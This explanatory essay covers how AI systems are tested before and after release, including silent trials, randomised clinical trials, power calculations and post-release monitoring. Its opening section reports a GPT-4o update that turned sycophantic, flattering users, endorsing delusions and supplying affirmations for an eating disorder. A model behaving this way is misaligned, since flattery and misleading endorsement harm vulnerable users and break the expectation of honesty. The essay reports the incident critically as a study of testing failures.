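The best-known failure of pre-release testing for a chatbot had less to do with slow effects. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. The update made the model sycophantic: it flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update got through the company's checks.

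The update combined several changes to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. One of them rewarded the model during training for replies like those users had given a thumbs-up. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

| Check before release | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
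| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat quality, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| A/B test with a small number of users | Thumbs up or down, preferences between replies, and patterns of use | Users seemed to like the new version |
| Expert testers | How the model felt in conversation | Some thought that its behaviour was slightly off |

None of the checks OpenAI used to decide whether to release a model measured sycophancy. The company had discussed the risk for some time and was researching emotional reliance, but that work wasn't yet part of the release process. The expert testers didn't name sycophancy as the problem, and some were more worried about a change in tone and style. The test results were good but a few people were uneasy, and the company launched the model because users in the A/B test had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision.

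OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. Complaints spread quickly. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reported that the model had supported delusions and destructive ideas. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations, and ChatGPT supplied lines celebrating hunger. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

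OpenAI then added tests for sycophancy to its release process. It promised to consider blocking a launch over problems such as deception, unreliability or personality flaws, even when the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B results were good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes to let volunteers try a model before release.

The company's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. That may explain how the training went wrong, but not why the checks missed the result. The main gap was that nobody tracked sycophancy. Users noticed the flattery within days, often in a single reply, so running old prompts through the model and grading the replies for sycophancy might well have caught it.

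A longer A/B test with the same measurements might not have helped, because people often like flattery. In one study from *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot without being told which was which. Asked to choose one to keep talking to, 54.6% picked the sycophantic one.

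The case is weaker evidence for trusting expert testers over numbers. The testers' unease was justified this time, but OpenAI hasn't published how often testers have been uneasy about updates that turned out to be harmless.

### Quantities missing from the records

A test can also miss a quality because developers use a proxy label, a recorded quantity that stands in for the one they care about. Suppose a hospital wants to find its sickest patients but trains a model to predict the cost of their care, because it already has billing records. Two patients are equally ill, but one lives far away and rarely comes in, so her care costs £2,000 a year while the other patient's costs £6,000. A model that predicted both costs exactly would wrongly rank her as much healthier. It would still get a perfect score on a held-out test that used the same label. To find the error, the hospital would have to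 measure illness in another way, for example by having doctors examine a random sample of patients.

A system can also shift work to people whose time the test does not measure. For example, a tool that drafts discharge letters might save doctors 5 minutes on each of 1,000 letters, or about 83 hours in total. If pharmacists then spend 20 minutes correcting the list of medicines in each of 300 of those letters, they lose 100 hours. A trial that timed only the doctors would show the time saved but not the time lost, no matter how long it ran.

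Harm to people who never use a system is even easier to miss. If a navigation app sends drivers down a quiet street, its records include the time drivers saved but not the added noise for residents. An A/B test on drivers wouldn't reveal this harm, because the residents aren't in either group. Hohnhold and colleagues likewise note that experiments that randomise users, like their own, aren't suited to measuring the effect on advertisers or publishers.

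Ibrahim and colleagues documented one such side effect of sycophantic chatbots in a randomised trial, where they asked participants about life outside the chat. They assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks. The sycophantic version would have looked better on chat ratings alone, since its users felt better understood and found the conversations more helpful, and their sense of being understood grew over the three weeks.

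But these users also became less satisfied with their dealings with other people, rating them 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 among users of the neutral chatbot. They spent just as much time with others, so a record of their social activity would have shown no change. The difference in satisfaction is small, and the researchers registered this measure in advance as exploratory, so another trial should repeat the finding before anyone relies on its size. The surveys also left out the users' friends and partners, who may have noticed effects of their own.

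## Silent trials, randomised trials and monitoring after release

A hospital can find out in stages what happens when people act on a system's output. It can first run the system on current patients without showing anyone the results, then let staff use it for a randomly chosen half of patients or wards, and then keep monitoring it for as long as it is in use.

### Silent trials

In a silent trial, a model runs on live cases, but the people making the decisions don't see its output. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes one at a children's hospital in Toronto. The model used ultrasound images of infants' swollen kidneys to predict which infants would need surgery for a blockage. These infants usually have repeated scans over several years, and some have painful tests that involve a catheter and radiation.

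The model had an AUC of 0.90 on a random fifth of the old images. In the silent trial, which began in August 2020, it classed every kidney as blocked, and its AUC on the 523 kidney images was 0.50, no better than chance.

The researchers noticed that the new patients were younger, that the balance between left and right kidneys had shifted, and that the images looked different. Giving the model each patient's age and the side of the kidney raised the AUC only to 0.51. Most of the problem was the file format, which had changed from JPEG in the old images to PNG in the new ones. When the researchers converted the new images to JPEG before running the model, the AUC rose to about 0.85. A random held-out test couldn't have found this fault, because the held-out images had the same format as the training images.

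The researchers had used the trial's images to find the fault, so they needed new ones for a fair test. They retrained the model on both sets and ran a second silent trial, in which the AUC was 0.91. At the chosen threshold, the model caught 97% of blockages but also flagged almost half of the unblocked kidneys.

A longer silent trial can also show whether accuracy changes over time. At Great Ormond Street Hospital in London, a model predicted how long children with heart conditions would stay. Researchers hid its predictions for six months and scored them month by month on 1,052 admissions, according to *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology*.

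A silent trial still measures historical risk, because the predictions don't influence anyone. It can't show whether doctors would follow the model's advice or whether following it would help. In Toronto, the recorded outcome was whether the child had surgery, which is a medical decision. If surgeons had seen the predictions, their decisions might have moved closer to the model's advice, making the model look more accurate even where its advice was wrong.

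Silent trials have received less attention than laboratory tests or clinical trials, according to *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence*. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, reports that researchers use different terms for them, report them in different ways and have no formal guidance. Melissa McCradden, who worked on the Toronto trial, now leads a project to write that guidance. She would like hospitals to be required to run a silent trial before they adopt an AI tool, according to the eye-care magazine mivision.

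### What a randomised trial costs

A randomised trial measures the effect of using a system, including how people respond to it. Because such trials are expensive, *AI as an intervention* (2025) recommends first learning as much as possible from silent trials and off-policy evaluation.

Suppose 10% of a hospital's patients deteriorate, and the hospital hopes that alerts will lower this to 9%. Researchers usually want 80% power, which is an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the effect is real. With the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

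n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

patients, where p₁ and p₂ are the event rates without and with the system.

| Event rate without alerts | Event rate with alerts | Patients needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 3,200 |
| 10% | 9% | 13,500 |
| 10% | 9.5% | 55,000 |
| 1% | 0.9% | 148,000 |

If the hospital assumed that staff would act on every alert when it hoped for a fall from 10% to 9%, and they act on only half, the rate will fall only to 9.5%. Because the effect is half as large, the trial needs about four times as many patients. A small pilot that measures how often staff act on alerts could therefore keep a hospital from running a large trial that has little chance of success.

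### Mammography in Sweden

AI systems had done well on archived mammograms for years before a large Swedish trial tested one in routine breast screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report the results for about 106,000 women. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other group, the software determined whether one or two radiologists would read each mammogram and helped them find suspicious areas. Tests on archived images couldn't show how radiologists would use this help, or whether one reader would be enough with it.

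The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers missed at screening and diagnosed before the next screening or within two years of the last one. A system could find more cancers at screening just by detecting slow-growing ones that would never have caused harm. If it also misses fewer dangerous cancers, the rate of interval cancers should fall.

| Result | With AI | Two radiologists |
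|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The trial tested whether AI-supported screening was non-inferior, meaning not worse than the usual method by more than a set margin, in this case a 20% higher interval cancer rate. The observed rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the system passed. The result doesn't establish that AI reduces interval cancers. By the formula above, confirming a fall from 1.76 to 1.55 per 1,000 would take about 590,000 women in each group.

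The increase in cancers found at screening was statistically significant. It appeared for invasive cancers but not for in-situ ones, which haven't spread into surrounding tissue. This is reassuring, because in-situ cancers are more likely to be harmless. The software also reduced the radiologists' reading workload. Together these results are strong evidence for using AI this way, at least in a programme like Sweden's.

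The interval cancer results appeared in January 2026, just over three years after the last women joined the trial in December 2022. Any effect on deaths from breast cancer will take longer to measure.

### A good model that prevented no clots

A trial at Vanderbilt's children's hospital in Nashville had a much less favourable result. The hospital had a model, validated in an earlier study, that estimated each child's risk of a blood clot. Walker, French and colleagues (2023), in *Model-Guided Decision-Making for Thromboprophylaxis and Hospital-Acquired Thromboembolic Events Among Hospitalized Children*, tested whether using the model would prevent clots. Software randomly divided 17,427 admissions into two groups. In the intervention group, when the model estimated a child's risk at 2.5% or more, a blood specialist reviewed the record and, where appropriate, advised the child's doctors to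 give a drug that prevents clots.

The model was still accurate during the trial. In the control group its AUC was 0.80, and it flagged 50 of the 58 children who developed clots. But the intervention group had 77 clots and the control group had 58, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.10). The advice was given for few of the flagged children, and doctors followed it for only about a quarter of those.

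| Stage in the intervention group | Admissions |
|---|---|
| The model flagged the child | 974 |
| A specialist reviewed the record | 490 |
| The specialist advised the drug | 287 |
| The child's doctors started it | 74 |

Specialists didn't review records at weekends or on holidays, and they ruled out many children for reasons such as a high risk of bleeding. Doctors who declined the advice often said the child was about to go home or have a central line removed.

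Those 74 children would have had about four clots without the drug if their rate had matched that of flagged children in the control group. Even if the drug had prevented all four, total clots would have fallen by only about 7%, and the researchers had planned the trial to detect a fall of about 40%. The trial is therefore good evidence that this way of using the model had little chance of helping, but weak evidence about whether the drug helps the children the model flags. *Adaptive validation strategies for real-world clinical artificial intelligence* (2025) argues that technical measures of medical AI often fail to predict its clinical impact.

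The Swedish software probably had an easier task, because radiologists were going to read each mammogram anyway and its advice was part of their normal work. In Nashville, a specialist had to contact another team and persuade it to give a child a drug that can cause bleeding. *AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support to Reduce Hospital-Acquired Venous Thromboembolism* (Walsh, Long and colleagues, 2025) describes another Vanderbilt trial, which tests a different approach in adults, an automatic alert in the patient's electronic record.

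### Spillovers and slow effects

Randomising individual patients can hide a system's effect if the same nurses look after both groups. Nurses may learn from alerts about some patients to notice warning signs in all of them. Both groups then improve, and the difference shrinks.

Researchers can avoid much of this by randomising whole wards. *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support* is the protocol for a trial of an early-warning system in 86 hospital units. The trial randomises units rather than patients or clinicians because clinicians move around the hospital. The system also runs silently in some comparison units, so the researchers can see which patients there would have triggered a warning.

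Randomising wards requires more patients, because patients on the same ward share staff and habits. The number needed rises by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × ρ,

where m is the number of patients per ward and ρ is the share of the variation in outcomes that lies between wards. With 300 patients per ward and a ρ of only 0.01, the factor is about 4. The trial that needed 13,500 patients in each group now needs about 54,000, or 180 wards in each group.

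Randomising larger units, such as towns, can also capture harm to people who never use the system. For example, to measure the noise that a navigation app brings to quiet streets, researchers could offer the app's new routes in some towns and not others, then survey residents in all of them.

#### Staggered rollout

Staff may object to a trial in which some clinics never get the system. In a stepped-wedge trial, every clinic gets it eventually, but researchers choose at random when each one starts. They can then compare clinics that have the system with clinics still waiting in the same month, which separates the system's effect from seasonal changes.

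*AI-Assisted Chest X-Ray Interpretation in Resource-Limited Settings* describes a trial of this kind at 13 Brazilian centres, where AI software helps general practitioners read chest X-rays. According to the protocol, the design is especially useful when people expect a tool to help and withholding it would be contentious. Data collection began in January 2026 and was due to last nine months, with results expected by January 2027.

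A staggered rollout can also reveal slow effects, because the earliest sites have used the system for months by the time the last ones start. But once every site has it, no comparison group remains. If doctors began to lose skill only in their second year with the software, a nine-month trial would miss the decline.

#### A lasting comparison group

To measure slower effects, an organisation can keep a small random group without the system for years. If that group is 5% of the people in the trial, the trial needs about 5.3 times as many people in total as one with equal groups. To detect a fall in the rate of an outcome from 10% to 9%, it would need about 142,000 people, of whom 7,100 would go without the system. A popular app has enough users for this, but most hospitals don't have enough patients.

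The same approach works in markets. Schmitt proves that random variation in how much people trade on a forecast is enough to estimate feedback that can't be measured from passive records. The possible error shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, so halving it takes four times as many. The proof covers only feedback one step ahead, so a fund would still need a longer comparison to learn how other traders adapt.

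### Monitoring a model that works

After release, a hospital needs to know whether its model is still accurate, but a model can appear less accurate because it helps patients. Walker and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring their model's accuracy only in the control group.

Suppose a model flags 100 of every 1,000 patients. Without alerts, 40 of the flagged patients and 45 of the other 900 would deteriorate. Because of the alerts, staff treat 80 flagged patients they would not otherwise have treated and prevent 20 deteriorations.

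| Measure | Without alerts | With alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Share of flagged patients who deteriorate | 40% | 20% |
| Share of deteriorations that the model flagged | 47% | 31% |
| Share of unflagged patients who stay well | 95% | 95% |

The model is as accurate as before, but two of the three measures are much worse. The third hasn't changed because the alerts didn't affect the care of unflagged patients. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) reports simulations in which apparent accuracy fell further as treatment became more common and more effective, although the model had not changed.

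A hospital could instead track its overall rate of patient deterioration, but that rate might fall because a bad flu season has ended, or stay high because staff ignore a good model.

#### Withheld alerts

The most direct remedy is to withhold a random sample of alerts and compare the predictions behind them with the actual outcomes. Ansari and colleagues point out that this amounts to a permanent randomised trial. It also raises an ethical problem once the alerts are part of normal care.

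If the hospital in the example has 1,000 alerts a month and withholds 5% of them, after a year it will have 600 withheld alerts, enough to estimate the share of correct alerts to within about 4 percentage points. But for every 100 alerts withheld, 20 patients deteriorate who otherwise would not have, so the monitoring causes about 120 extra deteriorations a year. Withholding alerts is much easier to justify while nobody knows whether they help. Vanderbilt's ethics board let Walker and colleagues run their trial without asking each family for consent, because the risk was minimal and asking would have been impractical.

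#### Causal adjustment

Ansari and colleagues propose a way to correct the accuracy figures without withholding alerts. The corrected share of flagged patients who would have deteriorated is

observed share − (effect of the model on the overall event rate) / (share of patients flagged).

In the example, the alerts lower the overall event rate by 2 percentage points, so the corrected share is 0.20 − (−0.02)/0.10 = 0.40, which matches the original figure.

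The hospital has to calculate the 2 points, because it can't observe them. The calculation uses the increase in treatment (8% of all patients) and the effect of treatment on each patient's risk (a fall of 25 points). If the hospital wrongly thought that treatment lowered risk by only 10 points, the corrected share would be 0.28, and it would conclude that a sound model had decayed.

In simulations, the corrected figures closely matched the true ones. In a real hospital, hidden confounding could bias the estimate of the treatment's effect unless that estimate came from a trial. The method also works only for models that make one yes-or-no prediction per patient, so it doesn't yet suit the Epic index.

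*Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2024) compares several ways of detecting decay in a model's performance. In its example, a doctor can arrange a follow-up appointment to help keep a patient from returning to hospital, and a model predicts the patient's risk of returning within 30 days with and without the appointment. Each monitoring method keeps a running total of the model's errors and raises an alarm when the total passes a limit.

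A method that ignored the effect of the appointments was the fastest to raise an alarm when accuracy fell for all patients, partly because the appointments had already made the model look worse, but it was among the slowest in some other cases. The most reliable method compared each patient's outcome with the predicted risk under the care the patient received, and checked whether the predictions were too extreme. It worked about as well on ordinary records as on data from randomly assigned appointments.

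If this holds in real hospitals, a hospital could often monitor a model without withholding anything. But the simulated records had no hidden confounding, which could bias the method in practice. Feng and colleagues also warn that the most accurate models can be the hardest to monitor with weighting methods, because doctors trust them and leave few high-risk patients untreated.

### Recurring local validation

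A model may also become less accurate because patients, equipment or record-keeping change. In *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation*, Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) recommend that each hospital test a model on its own past records, run it silently, adjust it to local patients, and repeat the validation regularly. They write that if a model for hospital readmissions worked equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, one would have to ask how, given how much the patients and care differ.

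The Toronto trial supports the case for repeated local testing, since no study elsewhere would find a local problem like a change of file format. After release, however, later rounds of testing need to withhold some alerts or correct for the model's effect on care. Otherwise, the hospital may replace a model that looks inaccurate only because its alerts helped prevent the outcomes it predicted.

### Models that change during the trial

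Developers often update a system before a trial of it has finished. The Swedish trial's results appeared more than four years after its first patient joined, which is longer than many AI products stay on the market. Published studies often omit which version they tested. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* examined 131 studies of AI for eye images and found that only 27% reported the version.

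A hospital doesn't always need a new trial for a new version. It can run the old and new versions side by side and hide the new one's output from staff. If the two versions give different alerts for only 2% of patients, and staff would respond to alerts from either version in the same way, the update can't change the overall event rate by more than 2 percentage points. If the difference is larger, a new trial may be worth the cost.

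*Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025) develops a cheaper method for evaluating models that keep changing. A clinic acts when a patient's predicted risk passes a fixed threshold, and researchers compare patients on either side of it, much as Gallo and colleagues did at Stanford. The outcome they measure can differ from the event the model predicts, so they can evaluate a model of long-term risk using outcomes that appear sooner. As with the Stanford estimate, the result applies mainly to patients near the threshold.

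### Control groups that refuse to work without AI

A trial needs some people to work without the system, and they may not agree. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran into this problem while studying software developers. In its first study, in early 2025, experienced developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI. A second study began that August with newer tools and 57 developers. The developers listed their planned tasks, and METR randomly chose which ones they could do with AI.

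Developers who had taken part in the first study now took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks the true gains are probably larger. Some developers refused to join because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI.

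Suppose a developer has 100 tasks that would each take 10 hours without AI. AI saves 10% of the time on 60 of them and 80% on the other 40, so it saves 38% overall. If the developer submits only the first 60, because the rest would be too tedious without AI, the study will find a saving of 10%, even though it randomises the submitted tasks.

METR had also cut its pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made more developers refuse to take part. It is considering higher pay, shorter experiments and tasks that participants can't choose. It could also randomise developers instead of tasks, so that each developer works either with or without AI throughout. That would stop developers from holding back particular tasks, but even more of them might refuse to join, and the results would be less precise.

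Doctors and nurses may also come to depend on their AI tools, so a hospital that wants a fair comparison should run its trial before that happens.

### What regulators require

*From Algorithm to Bedside*, a 2026 guide for clinicians, reports that regulators rarely require monitoring after release and that most medical AI tools in use are never systematically re-evaluated. It cites an analysis of AI devices cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which found that most were authorised based on retrospective studies at a single site. A device can therefore reach patients without anyone having measured its effect on them.

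Regulators are interested in the problem, and several of Feng's co-authors work at the FDA. In 2025 Paragon Health Institute, an American think tank, proposed that AI devices be retested periodically, and less often if they prove stable. Devices whose design makes their output unpredictable would also have their performance monitored continuously. Even if a regulator adopted such rules, hospitals would have to work out how to implement them. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found many calls for clear ownership, reporting channels and plans for retiring models, but little direct evidence of how organisations do any of this.
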